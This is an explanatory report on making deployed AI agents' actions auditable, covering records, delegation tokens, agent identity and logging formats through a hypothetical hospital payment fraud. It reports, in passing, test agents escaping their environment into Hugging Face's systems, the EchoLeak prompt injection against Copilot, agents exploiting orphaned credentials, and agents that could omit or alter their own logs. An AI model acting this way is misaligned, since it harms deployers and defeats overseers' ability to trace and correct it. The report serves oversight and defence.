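# Records, data lineage and access controls: what makes the actions of deployed AI agents auditable

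## What an audit of an AI agent has to establish

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by using other software, with little step-by-step human direction. Organizations use agents to pay invoices, edit medical records, change code and send messages. An audit of an agent is an attempt to establish from evidence what the agent did, who authorized it, and whether it followed the rules. That evidence must already exist when the audit begins, but often it does not. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Auditable Agents* that nobody could answer such questions with confidence for most agents now in use.

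Public bodies have raised the same concern. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, lists auditability among the risks of agents in its *GenAI* guidance, because long chains of steps can make an outcome hard to trace or explain. In May 2026, six cyber-security agencies from five countries named "accountability gaps" as a risk of agents in joint guidance announced by CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies involved.

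### How an agent acts

Most agents are built around a language model, which by itself only produces text. The software around the model, called the harness, turns that text into action. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from a platform for sharing AI models, describes the harness as a loop that calls the model, carries out any tool calls the model returns, and determines when the run is over. A tool call is a request that makes another system, called the target system, do something, such as query a database or send a payment.

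In each turn of the loop, the harness assembles an input from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the task, and any documents or earlier results that belong to the task. The model returns text, which may contain a tool call and its arguments, such as an account number and an amount. The harness passes any call to the target system, adds the reply to the input and calls the model again. A trace is the stored sequence of inputs, outputs, tool calls and results from one run.

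A trace records what passed through the agent's harness, which may not match the state of the target system. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of an agent that ends its run by saying it has booked a flight. An auditor can confirm that the reservation exists only by checking the reservations database.

### A payment to the wrong account

In this hypothetical case, a hospital uses an agent in its accounts-payable office. The agent reads an email that appears to come from a regular supplier and gives new bank details. It updates the supplier file and then pays the supplier's $48,200 invoice into the new account, which does not belong to the supplier. The hospital notices the loss 75 days later.

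The hospital is the deployer, the organization that put the agent into use and is responsible for what it does. The hospital's investigators would have to look in at least six places.

| Place | What it may hold |
|---|---|
| Model provider | The text that the harness sent to the model, and the text that came back |
| Harness | The trace of the run, including each tool call and its result |
| Email system | The message itself, the sender's address and the time of arrival |
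| Supplier database | The old and new bank details, and the login that changed them |
| Payment platform | The payment instruction, the receiving account and the time of payment |
| Approval queue | Whether a person released the change or the payment, and when |

None of these actions would look alarming alone, because the hospital set the agent up to read email, edit supplier files and pay invoices. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident logs, states: "The unit of harm is a *sequence*, not a single action". An auditor needs the order of events as well as the events, and here the sequence spans systems that different companies operate.

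The evidence from real incidents is scattered in the same way. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their restricted environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. Losey writes in *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence* that the records needed to understand such an incident may be in the model environment, the software that coordinates the agents, cloud infrastructure, other companies' platforms and the tools that defenders used after the alarm.

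### Logs and records

All six of the hospital's systems are likely to write logs, which are time-ordered lists of events that software produces automatically. A record is information that someone keeps as evidence of an activity, under rules on who may change it and how long it must be kept. ISO 15489, the international standard titled *Information and documentation — Records management* (2016), also defines a record by its use as evidence. If the harness overwrites its entries every Sunday, the line about the supplier file is only a log entry. It becomes a record if the hospital copies it into protected storage and sets a date before which nobody may delete it.

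According to the Digital Preservation Coalition's *What is a record*, a record needs context (who created it, in which business process, and how it relates to other records) and structure (which software made it and in what format) as well as content. An investigator can learn little from a line that reads "48200 OK" without knowing which system wrote it or what "OK" referred to.

ISO 15489 asks for four qualities before a record counts as authoritative evidence:

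- Authenticity: someone can prove that the record is what it purports to be, and that its stated author made it at the stated time. The hospital can prove, for example, that the agent changed the bank details at 09:14, and that no clerk entered the change later under the agent's name.
- Reliability: the content is a full and accurate account of the event. An entry with the amount and the receiving account meets this standard, and an entry that reads only "payment sent" does not.
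- Integrity: the record is complete and unaltered, and any authorised addition is visible as an addition. The approval history holds the same entries on day 75 as on the day of the payment, and a manager's later comment carries its own date.
- Usability: people can find the record, retrieve it and present it in reasonable time. Starting from the invoice number, an investigator can pull up the email, the change and the payment the same afternoon.

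ISO also says that, to be reliable, records should be created at the time of the event or soon afterwards, by people with direct knowledge or by systems that routinely handle the transaction. If the hospital asks its agent on day 75 to explain the payment, the answer is a new text written long after the run, and it cannot replace a record of the run.

The same four qualities are a legal requirement for US federal agencies. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, requires agencies to build controls for each of them into their electronic systems or into an accompanying recordkeeping system, and it lists audit trails as one way to secure integrity. An audit trail is a set of records sufficient to reconstruct who did what, when and under what authority. Guidance specific to AI is at an earlier stage. In March 2026 the committee behind ISO 15489 registered a project on records that AI systems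 generate or that relate to their use, and ISO lists the project as under development.

### The auditor's questions

Good records are a means to a verdict, and Nian and colleagues set out what the verdict has to contain. They reserve the word accountability for the goal, which is that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and who was responsible. Auditability is the property of the system that makes this possible, and auditing is the work of reconstruction. They write the verdict as

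V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action, c the context in which it happened, ν the finding (comply or violate), r the responsible component or chain of components, and σ the protection on the evidence. Without any one of the five, they argue, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy.

In the hospital's case, the inquiry has to answer six questions. One is which agent acted, and for whom. The hospital may run several agents, each acting on the authority of a person or organization, called its principal. If the agents share a login, the supplier database will show that login but not which agent used it.

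An audit also has to establish what the agent did, in enough detail to reconstruct it. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so an auditor can tell that something happened but not what. The hospital would have the same problem if its log recorded only "Supplier file updated", without the old and new account numbers.

The auditor also has to know what the agent had read before it acted, which the payment entry doesn't show. If the only relevant text was the fraudulent email, the hospital will look at how it screens incoming messages. If the agent had also opened a notice from the supplier saying it would never change its bank details by email, the hospital will look at how the agent handled conflicting information.

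An audit must also establish which rules and permissions applied on the day, since these may differ from those in force 75 days later. A list of permissions shows that the agent was able to edit the supplier file, but it takes a record of the run to show that the agent did so. Zhao (2026) draws this distinction between configurations and run records in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. The record must also contain whatever the rule depends on. Suppose the hospital's policy requires a member of staff to confirm new bank details by telephone before any payment. If no system has a field for the telephone call, an auditor cannot decide whether anyone followed the policy. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that when a required field is absent from every relevant step, the outcome is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate", however many other events the log contains.

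The fifth question is whether the record is complete and unaltered. A log that no one has tampered with can still lack an event that no system recorded. Zhao points out that financial auditors already test separately whether recorded events happened and whether every event that happened was recorded.

Last, the hospital will want to know why the agent acted. The reason is not a separate part of Nian and colleagues' verdict, and an auditor can often establish a breach without it, but the hospital needs it to prevent a second payment.

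A deployer's own assurances can be too loose for any of these questions to bite on. The hospital might tell its insurer that "a person approves every change of bank details". On Zhao's definition, an auditor can check such a claim only if it fixes four things in advance:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records that would settle it, and who writes each of them
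- the rule for reaching a verdict

Once the hospital has fixed these, a single genuine change without an approval contradicts the claim, provided the approval queue's record is complete for the period. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every change, and must find an approval for each. Without that evidence, even thousands of approved changes may not establish the claim, and if no unapproved change turns up either, the auditor cannot decide whether it is true. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events, with the first of these duties applying from December 2027, but Zhao notes that it does not specify which records settle a given claim.

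### Three kinds of cause

Explaining why an incident happened requires a wider search than checking whether the agent complied with its rules. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrow from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three kinds and match each to the information that would confirm it or rule it out. System factors come from how developers built the agent and stay the same across uses. Contextual factors are specific to the task and its surroundings. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent handled information, and they are the closest of the three to the harm in the chain of causes.

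| Kind of cause | Where it arises | Possible form in the invoice case | Information that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, harness | The system prompt has no instruction on changes of bank details | System prompt, logs of harness components, system documentation and change logs |
| Contextual | Task definition, tools, information | A fraudulent email reaches the inbox; the agent has write access to the supplier file | User prompts, outside material the agent took in, details of each tool: version, permissions, state, errors |
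| Cognitive | Observation, understanding, decision-making, execution | The agent passes over an unfamiliar sender's address | Reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions |

Ezell and colleagues group this information under three headings: activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of tools. Details of tools mainly help with context, system documentation mainly helps with system factors, and activity logs help with all three kinds of cause. Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, are among the few items relevant to every kind of cause, as are the model's responses and actions. A hospital that kept its documentation and tool settings but lost the reasoning trace could examine the causes in the first two rows of the table but would have little evidence about the third.

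An audit needs some details that are easy to overlook, such as a tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. Ezell and colleagues want developers to retain this information, for example the contents of a shopping cart. For the hospital, it would include the supplier file as it stood just before the change. Ezell and colleagues also separate what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep for investigators. Activity logs may contain personal data, so a report could include a redacted version while the developer or deployer keeps the full one.

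Their case study shows that an outsider without such material can establish only part of what went wrong. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Researchers reported the vulnerability and Microsoft fixed it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could establish that the harness had failed to filter the malicious input. They could not establish whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for a trusted request, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. They write that investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning traces and the change logs for Copilot's defenses to settle this. The two explanations call for different repairs, and the hospital would have to distinguish between them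 for its own email too.

The framework is a way of generating hypotheses. Its list of causes is not exhaustive, and system and contextual factors can overlap. In the framework, "cognitive error" means a visible flaw in output or behavior and does not imply a human-like mind. A reasoning trace does not always match the process that produced the action.

### Why agents strain ordinary logging

AI agents don't fit well into companies' long-standing practices for logging software or supervising staff. They work at the speed of software, but FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* cautions that they may lack the transparency and predictability that conventional supervision depends on.

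Because agents act quickly, they can leave a very large number of records to audit. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) expect that the scale and range of automated actions could grow exponentially as agents spread. The Hugging Face break-in shows how large an investigation can get. According to Losey, OpenAI's investigation involved more than seven billion logs, Hugging Face reviewed between 15,000 and 17,000 attack events, and both companies needed AI models to do the work. The hospital's case might depend on only a few dozen entries, but they would sit among 75 days of ordinary payments that look much the same.

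Agents also delegate work to one another. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which Agent A delegates a task to Agent B, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not that A started the task or that B chose the add-on during the run. An auditor who relied only on the log would blame B. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for keeping such trails coherent to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that distributes work among the agents. This is workable inside one company, but harder to apply when a hospital's agent deals with a supplier's agent and each side runs its own software.

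With conventional software, an engineer who lacks a log can often reproduce a fault by running the program again on the same input. Agents vary from run to run, so a rerun may not reproduce the fault. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts, whose chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. Similarly, if the hospital's agent falls for such an email one time in four, three independent reruns would all fail to reproduce the fault about 42% of the time, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that the agent was not at fault.

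A faithful rerun is also hard to set up. According to Ezell and colleagues, it requires the complete inputs to the model, the same model version and runtime environment, and the same settings, such as the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies. After 75 days the provider may have withdrawn that version, and the supplier file no longer holds the details the agent found there. A rerun can still show whether the agent is capable of the mistake, but the hospital needs the original trace, if anyone kept it, to find out what the agent did on the day of the payment.

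## Identity and access: whose authority the agent acted under

To find out which agent changed the supplier's bank details, the hospital would start with the login that the supplier database recorded beside the change. The login is there because of access control, the rules and software that determine who may do what in a system. Organizations set up access control to keep out unauthorized people and programs, but it also leaves evidence of who acted and on whose authority.

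### How access control produces evidence

Before a target system accepts a change, the caller, which may be a person or a program, normally gives an identifier, such as a user name. The system authenticates the caller by checking a credential, such as a password or a secret key, that only the holder of that identifier should have. It then authorizes the request by comparing it with the permissions for that identifier. If the request passes, the system makes the change and records the identifier in its log. The identifier shows who acted only if nobody else used the credential, so when agents share a login, it doesn't show which of them acted.

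Permissions are also evidence, because they limit what could have happened. Suppose the hospital runs 40 agents, each with its own credential, and only three had permission to edit the supplier file on the day of the change. The hospital could rule out the other 37 even if it had lost the log of the change. This works only if the database enforced the permissions and the hospital kept a history of them.

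Broad permissions weaken this evidence. If all 40 agents can edit the supplier file, the list of permissions rules out none of them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, warns that agents with wide access may pursue their goals through unexpected tools or data. Even an agent with narrow permissions may find an orphaned credential, one nobody manages any more, and use it to gain further access. The list therefore rules out the 37 agents without edit permission only if none of them had found such a credential.

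### Four ways to connect an agent

Deployers can connect an agent to a target system in four main ways, and each leaves a different log entry for the same change of bank details.

| Arrangement | Entry in the supplier database's log | What the auditor still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a clerk's login | The clerk changed the bank details | Whether the clerk or an agent acted |
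| 40 agents share one service account | The service account changed the bank details | Which of the 40 acted, and for whom |
| The agent has its own identity | Invoice agent 17 changed the bank details | For whom it acted |
| The agent has its own identity and a delegation token | Invoice agent 17 changed the bank details for the accounts-payable manager | Whether the manager meant to authorize this change |

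When an agent uses a clerk's login, the log records the agent's actions as the clerk's. The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) calls this impersonation, and says that if A impersonates B, A is "indistinguishable from B in that context". NIST reports that people now commonly share their own credentials with agents, and that many run agents on their own computers under their own accounts. The log would name the clerk for the action at 09:14 even if she was away from her desk. A dishonest clerk could also change the bank details herself and blame the agent. In both cases the hospital lacks non-repudiation, which means evidence strong enough that whoever took an action cannot credibly deny it.

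A service account is a login for software. When 40 agents share one service account, the payment log alone doesn't show which of them made a payment. If the payment platform also logs network addresses, and the agents run on five machines with eight on each, the address narrows the 40 to eight. The hospital could then search those eight agents' traces for the payment, provided it had kept them all. The hospital also can't use permissions to rule out any of the 40 agents, because the shared account must have every permission that any of them needs. Even an agent that only sends payment reminders could have edited the supplier file.

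There may be more than forty candidates. Many programs log in with a static API key, a fixed string of characters that they send with each request. NIST points out that such a key does not prove identity, because any person or program that obtains it can use it. Developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, so the candidates would include anyone who had read one of those files.

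Giving each agent its own identity removes most of this doubt, but that identity can refer to a piece of software or to a particular running instance of it. Flanagan (2026), describing a discussion at an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) meeting in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, writes that specialists have often been imprecise about this difference. If the hospital runs 40 copies of one program under the name "invoice agent", the log again leaves 40 candidates. An auditor needs an identifier that singles out the instance, and preferably the run.

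An agent's own identity also does not show which principal it acted for. If an agent works only for accounts payable, the hospital can look up its owner in a register. A register is not enough when an agent serves many people at once, so each request has to carry the principal's name. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, lists serving many people at once as one reason why identity systems designed for human accounts do not suit agents.

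Evidence on how many deployers use each arrangement is thin. In *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, a position paper, Kalyanasundaram writes that organizations typically treat agents as human users, shared service accounts or stateless workloads (programs that keep nothing from one request to the next). Kalyanasundaram works for WSO2, a company that sells identity software. NIST's remark about borrowed credentials draws on public comments and conversations with industry. Both sources offer informed impressions, which are not enough to estimate the percentage of deployers using each arrangement.

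### Passing authority from a person to an agent

RFC 8693 defines a way to identify both the principal and the agent in one credential. It extends OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program act within limits without holding anyone's password. The program presents a token, a piece of data that an authorization server issues and usually signs. Among the token's fields, called claims, "sub" identifies the subject, on whose behalf the request is made, and "act" identifies the actor, who makes it.

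In the hospital, the exchange would go as follows:

1. The accounts-payable manager signs in, and the authorization server issues a token with her as the subject. The token may include a "may_act" claim, which states that the invoice agent may act for her.
2. The invoice agent authenticates with its own credential and receives a token that identifies the agent.
3. The agent's harness sends both tokens to the authorization server, the manager's as the "subject token" and the agent's as the "actor token". It names the supplier database as the target and asks for permission to edit supplier records.
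4. The server validates both tokens, checks the hospital's policy and issues a new token. The subject is the manager, the actor is the invoice agent, and the token expires after, say, five minutes.
5. The agent presents the new token to the supplier database together with the new bank details. The database checks the token, makes the change and logs both names.

The arrangement can fail as evidence at step 3, because the actor token is optional. If the harness sends only the manager's token, the new token may identify only her, and the agent is again impersonating her. The arrangement can also fail at step 5, because the standard defines what goes into the token but leaves the hospital to decide what its database logs. If the database logs only the subject, the log will show that the manager changed the bank details, even though the token also named the agent.

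Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If the hospital cancels the manager's token at 09:12, the token that the agent obtained from it at 09:11 may still work at 09:14. An auditor therefore needs the issue and expiry times of the token the agent used, as well as the time the manager's authority ended. Short lifetimes limit how long a token can outlast that authority, and one of the standard's examples uses a token that lasts 60 seconds.

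### A chain of two agents

Now suppose that the invoice agent hands the payment itself to a second agent. The payment agent receives the invoice agent's token and exchanges it for one that the payment platform will accept. The authorization server puts the earlier actor inside the claim for the current one. Without the issuer and the times, the new token would look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "accounts-payable-manager",
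  "aud": "payment-platform",
  "scope": "pay-invoice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "invoice-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The "aud" claim identifies the system that should accept the token, and "scope" lists what the holder may do there. The outermost actor is the current one, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. The auditor can see that the manager's authority passed to the invoice agent and then to the payment agent. The log in Nian and colleagues' example of Agent A and Agent B lacked this link.

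Under the standard, the platform must consider only the top-level claims and the current actor when deciding whether to accept the payment. Earlier actors in the chain are "informational only", so the invoice agent's name is there purely as history. Payments go through without it, so nobody is likely to notice that it is missing until an investigator looks for it.

The record of which agents acted could easily be lost when one token is exchanged for another. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 8693 permits nested actors but gives no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the chain from one exchange to the next. One company's server might copy an invoice agent's name into the new token while another's drops it. The paper proposes six profiles, which differ in how much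 of the chain a recipient sees and in whether the chain is only declared or also verified. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds that existing standards also lack a consistent way to show, across different types of token, that an agent is acting for a person.

Both proposals are individual drafts, which have no formal standing until the IETF takes them up. Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) is a request, made to the IETF in May, for a session on the auditability of agents that work across several organizations. The IETF turned it down in July, but Flanagan reports that a session under the same name took place at the later meeting in San Francisco. For now, a hospital can rely on a delegation chain only where it controls the authorization server or has tested how the other party's server behaves.

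### What a delegation token leaves open

A delegation token is evidence that the manager let the agent edit supplier records, but not that she knew about this change, partly because the token's scope may be as broad as "edit suppliers". NIST mentions two ways to be more specific. Rich Authorization Requests let a program request permission for one particular transaction. Transaction Tokens, still in development, are meant to carry the details of an authorization along a chain of people and agents, so that permissions narrow as they pass down the chain.

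With the first of these, the hospital could issue a token that permits one payment of $48,200 to one account. It would then have an exact record of what the manager's authority covered. But the token might not have prevented the loss. If the authorization server took the account number from the supplier file, which the agent had already changed, the token would have authorized payment to the thief.

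The hospital could instead ask the manager to approve each request. That ties a person to the transaction, but approvals become less reliable as requests multiply, because a person who gets too many requests from an agent learns to click "allow" without reading. NIST compares the problem to attacks that send a victim repeated login prompts until the victim accepts one. If the approval queue shows that the manager approved 60 requests in three minutes, her approval of the new bank details is poor evidence that she looked at them.

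A stolen token can also put the agent's name on someone else's action, because many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. NIST recommends the Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) protocol to guard against this. The agent signs a fresh proof for each request with a private key that it never sends. A thief who copies the token but not the key cannot produce the proof.

None of this would have exposed the fraudulent email. Joint guidance from CISA and its partner agencies recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity with narrow permissions. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the guidance also describes compromised agents with excessive permissions that approve payments while looking legitimate in audit logs. The hospital's log could contain the right agent, the right manager and a valid token alongside the wrong bank account. The hospital could use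 identity records to identify which agent's trace to read, but it would need the trace itself to explain what happened.

Naming the principal also creates a privacy risk. Flanagan worries that identifiers for agents could let different services link a person's activities. An agent's requests may reveal what someone wants and under what constraints. A flight request, for instance, could reveal the traveler's medical condition and a job interview they want to keep private. Flanagan also notes that a service can often check an agent's authority without knowing who gave it. Jones and colleagues allow for this by letting a token carry a pseudonym for the user. The hospital could send the payment platform a code instead of the manager's name and keep the record linking the two. The platform's log entries could then be traced to her only while the hospital kept that record.

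### Named users in healthcare

Most US hospitals have had to comply with the HIPAA Security Rule, which includes rules about named users, since 2005. It protects electronic health information about identifiable patients. It usually wouldn't apply to a supplier payment, but it covers the systems an agent works in when it edits medical records.

Under the HIPAA Security Rule, an organization must give each user a unique name or number for "identifying and tracking user identity" (45 CFR 164.312). The same section requires audit controls, meaning equipment, software or procedures that record and examine activity in systems with patient data. The organization must also regularly review the resulting records, such as audit logs and access reports (45 CFR 164.308). Reviewers need the unique names or numbers to tell who took each logged action, and they need to read the logs regularly to catch misuse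 while it is going on.

The rule defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access" and does not mention AI agents, so a lawyer could argue about whether an agent needs its own number. Even if it does not, a hospital that lets a records agent work under a nurse's login can no longer rely on her number to track what she did, which weakens its evidence about a user whom the rule certainly covers.

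The rule also requires a procedure for reaching patient data in an emergency. Many hospitals meet it with "break-glass" access. A doctor who doesn't normally have access to a patient's record can override the restriction, usually after typing a reason, and the system logs the access and flags it for review. This works less well for agents, because an agent can generate a plausible reason for every record it opens and doesn't have to answer for it as a doctor does. A hospital could address this by letting only a named person trigger the override on an agent's behalf.

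A login can be misused even when every user has their own. Memorial Healthcare System, a Florida hospital operator, lets staff at independent doctors' offices open its patient records. The US health department (HHS) reports in *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (2017) that someone used the login of a former employee of one such office every day from April 2011 to April 2012 without anyone noticing. The login gave access to the names, birth dates and social security numbers of 80,000 people.

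Memorial reported improper access to the data of 115,143 people in all. Its investigation found that 12 people at affiliated offices had also opened records improperly, according to the HIPAA Journal. JD Supra's legal commentary *Want to Know Why Memorial Healthcare Systems Is Paying HHS OCR* links the security failures to identity theft and fraudulent tax returns. Memorial paid $5.5 million to settle what HHS called "potential violations" and agreed to a corrective plan.

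Memorial had access policies, but HHS found that it lacked procedures for reviewing, changing and ending users' access. It also failed to review its activity records regularly, although its own analyses had identified that risk several times between 2007 and 2012. The login in the records belonged to someone who had left, and the HHS announcement does not identify who was using it. A unique login links activity to one account, but it identifies a person only while that person alone controls the login.

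The employee had worked for a different organization, which makes it harder to end access on time, because the hospital may not hear that someone has left. In January 2025, HHS proposed a revision of the Security Rule that included a duty to notify certain other organizations within 24 hours when a worker's access changes or ends.

Agents' credentials can stay active after they are no longer needed in the same way. If the hospital replaces its invoice agent but leaves the old key active, anyone who finds the key can edit the supplier file under the old agent's name. This misuse is easy to search for, because a retired agent should produce no new log entries. But the hospital needs a record of when it retired each agent, and someone has to run the search.

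### Identities for agents that live for minutes

Giving a separate identity to every agent that exists only for one task may seem unmanageable if an administrator has to set up each account by hand. If the hospital starts 2,000 agent runs a day and each account takes five minutes to set up, the administrator would need about 167 hours for every day of operation, plus time to delete the accounts afterward. A shared service account then looks like the only practical choice.

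The Coalition for Secure AI proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity bound to claims that others can verify. Software can issue such identities. One existing option is SPIFFE, a framework for giving cryptographic identities to running programs, which is implemented by software called SPIRE. When a program starts, SPIRE checks facts about it, such as which machine it runs on and which software image it came from. If these match a rule that an administrator wrote beforehand, SPIRE issues an identity that expires automatically. The administrator writes one rule for each kind of agent, however many runs there are. For target systems that need an account in advance, Booth and colleagues list SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and revoking identities across several systems.

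Expiry also solves much of the Memorial problem, because a credential that lasts ten minutes cannot stay in use for a year. NIST advises giving short-lived agents short-lived credentials. In September, the agency finalized its guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse (NIST, 2026).

Issuing identities automatically requires the hospital to keep a record of each one. By the time it notices its loss on day 75, it will have issued 150,000 identities, and nearly all of them will have expired. An entry that reads "agent 7f3a-91" is useless without the record of its issue, which shows the program, its version, the machine and the run. The hospital also has to protect these records, since an administrator who could alter them could make it look as if a different agent had made the payment.

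Some deployments don't fit the scheme well. NIST acknowledges that agents on employees' own computers are hard to bring into a central register. It considers consumers' agents a greater challenge, because a company that receives a request may be unable to tell whether the agent or its user sent it, especially if the user has shared a password. Older target systems may accept only one login for all software. In that case the hospital could send requests through a gateway that authenticates each agent and logs its name before using the shared login, but the target system's log would still show only the shared account.

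### NIST's project on agent identity

The most substantial public effort on these questions in the United States comes from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds working examples of security systems from commercial products. In the center's February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how an organization can tie an agent's actions to a human authorization so that nobody can later deny them. They also ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, and how to limit permissions when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. The center intends to test answers in its laboratories and publish a practice guide.

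The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November 10 conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST published its August post partly in reply to those comments, then released Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October. The listing still calls the demonstration project "planned", so deployers have NIST's advice on existing standards but no tested design to copy.

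Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the federal government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

NIST's project will begin with agents inside an enterprise, where one organization can control both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources to possible later work. The hospital's own invoice agent falls within the project's first stage. If an agent belonging to the supplier had sent the email with the new bank details, the hospital would have no comparable guidance on how to establish whose agent it was.

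## Capture: which actions get recorded and which are missed

Access control can put the right name on a log entry, but software still has to capture the event by writing that entry. Capture can fail completely, leaving no entry, or partly, omitting a detail the auditor needs.

### Five places to record a payment

Software can record the agent's payment at the model provider, in the harness, on a tool server, in the payment platform or on the network.

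The model provider's log can contain both the fraudulent email and the model's request to pay $48,200. The request alone doesn't prove that a payment followed, because the harness may block the call or fail to complete it. The platform's reply reaches the provider only if the harness calls the model again with that reply in the input.

The harness can record more than any other single component, since the whole trace passes through it. But it can miss actions taken by programs that some agents write and run. If the invoice agent writes a script that pays 30 invoices, the harness may log one command instead of 30 payments. It also doesn't log payments that a thief makes with a stolen copy of the agent's key.

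A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents and translates their calls into requests to target systems. It can log the exact arguments of each call, and one server can do this for many agents with different harnesses. Its log normally lacks the email and anything else the agent read through other tools. It also lacks any request that goes straight to the payment platform.

The payment platform can record a payment however the request arrived, so its log is the best evidence that money moved, but it contains nothing about the email. Target systems also often record changes better than reads. For example, the supplier database might log the new bank details but not that the agent had looked up the supplier's telephone number a minute earlier and never used it.

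Equipment on the hospital's network can log that the agent's machine connected to the payment platform at 09:16 and how much data it sent. Most such connections are encrypted, so the log lacks the payment amount and account unless the hospital routes traffic through a proxy that decrypts it. Network logs are more useful for finding connections that no approved tool should make. They don't help when the agent runs in a vendor's cloud and its traffic never crosses the hospital's network.

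The hospital therefore needs at least the platform's log, to establish what happened to the money, and the harness's log, to establish what led up to it. Kühlewind similarly argues that existing system logs, tracing systems and authorization frameworks each capture one aspect of what a system did, but lack a shared way to connect a user's intent with the resulting action.

An agent that records its own actions could omit or alter entries without anyone outside noticing (Sharif, 2026). Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed log format for agents, recommends an independent recorder, such as a gateway that logs each request before forwarding it, for any agent whose identity an outside authority has vouched for. A gateway records only the requests that pass through it, so the hospital would also have to block other routes to the payment platform.

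### A minimal record of the payment

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for the data engineers use to monitor software. Two of its published formats show what an entry might contain. Both describe spans, which are records of one operation, such as a tool call, with its start and end. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls and tool calls, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agent runs.

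Agent Audit Trail is designed for auditors, but it is not an adopted standard. Raza Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, submitted it to the IETF as an individual draft. The IETF's page for the first version, from March 2026, lists no working group or other publication stream. The second version, from August, expires in February 2027 unless he renews it. OpenTelemetry's conventions come from a large project, but they were also unfinished in April 2026, when their status was "Development".

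The table sets out a minimal record of the hospital's payment and compares it with the two formats.

| Field | Entry for the payment | OpenTelemetry | Sharif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Run 2208, event 14 | Tool-call ID, if available | Record ID and the previous record's ID |
| Time | 09:16:02 UTC | Start and end of the span | Timestamp |
| Agent | Invoice agent 17, version 2.3 | ID, name and version, if available, in the span for the run | Agent ID and version |
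| Principal | Accounts-payable manager | No field | No field |
| Action | Pay invoice | Operation name; tool name recommended | Action type and tool name |
| Arguments | Invoice number, $48,200, receiving account | Only if the deployer opts in | Hash only |
| Result | Accepted, with the platform's payment reference | Only if the deployer opts in; error type after a failure | Outcome, and a hash of the reply |
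| Rule | Payment policy, version 4 | No field | Optional reference in a decision record |

Neither format has a field for the principal. Sharif's draft can record a person who overrides the agent and the type of credential the agent used, but not the manager who gave it authority to pay. A deployer would have to add a field for the principal or look the principal up in the authorization server's records.

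The formats also leave out the receiving account, the most important detail in this case. OpenTelemetry's conventions advise against recording instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. Tool arguments and results are also opt-in. For a successful tool call, the conventions strictly require only the operation's name, "execute_tool". If a hospital installed a conforming tool and kept the default settings, its records on day 75 could list the tool calls without any account numbers.

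Sharif's draft goes further and forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit record, which instead holds a hash of the arguments, a short string that software computes from them. The same arguments always produce the same hash, and changing one digit produces a different one. The hospital can't read the account number from the hash. But if it has the number from the payment platform, along with the other arguments in their original format, it can recompute the hash and confirm that the agent sent that number.

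Hashing may also protect less than the draft suggests. The draft states that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the data, but an attacker can guess the data and test each guess. An attacker who knows the invoice number, the amount and the format would have only 100 million possibilities to test for an eight-digit account number, and an ordinary laptop could try them all in minutes.

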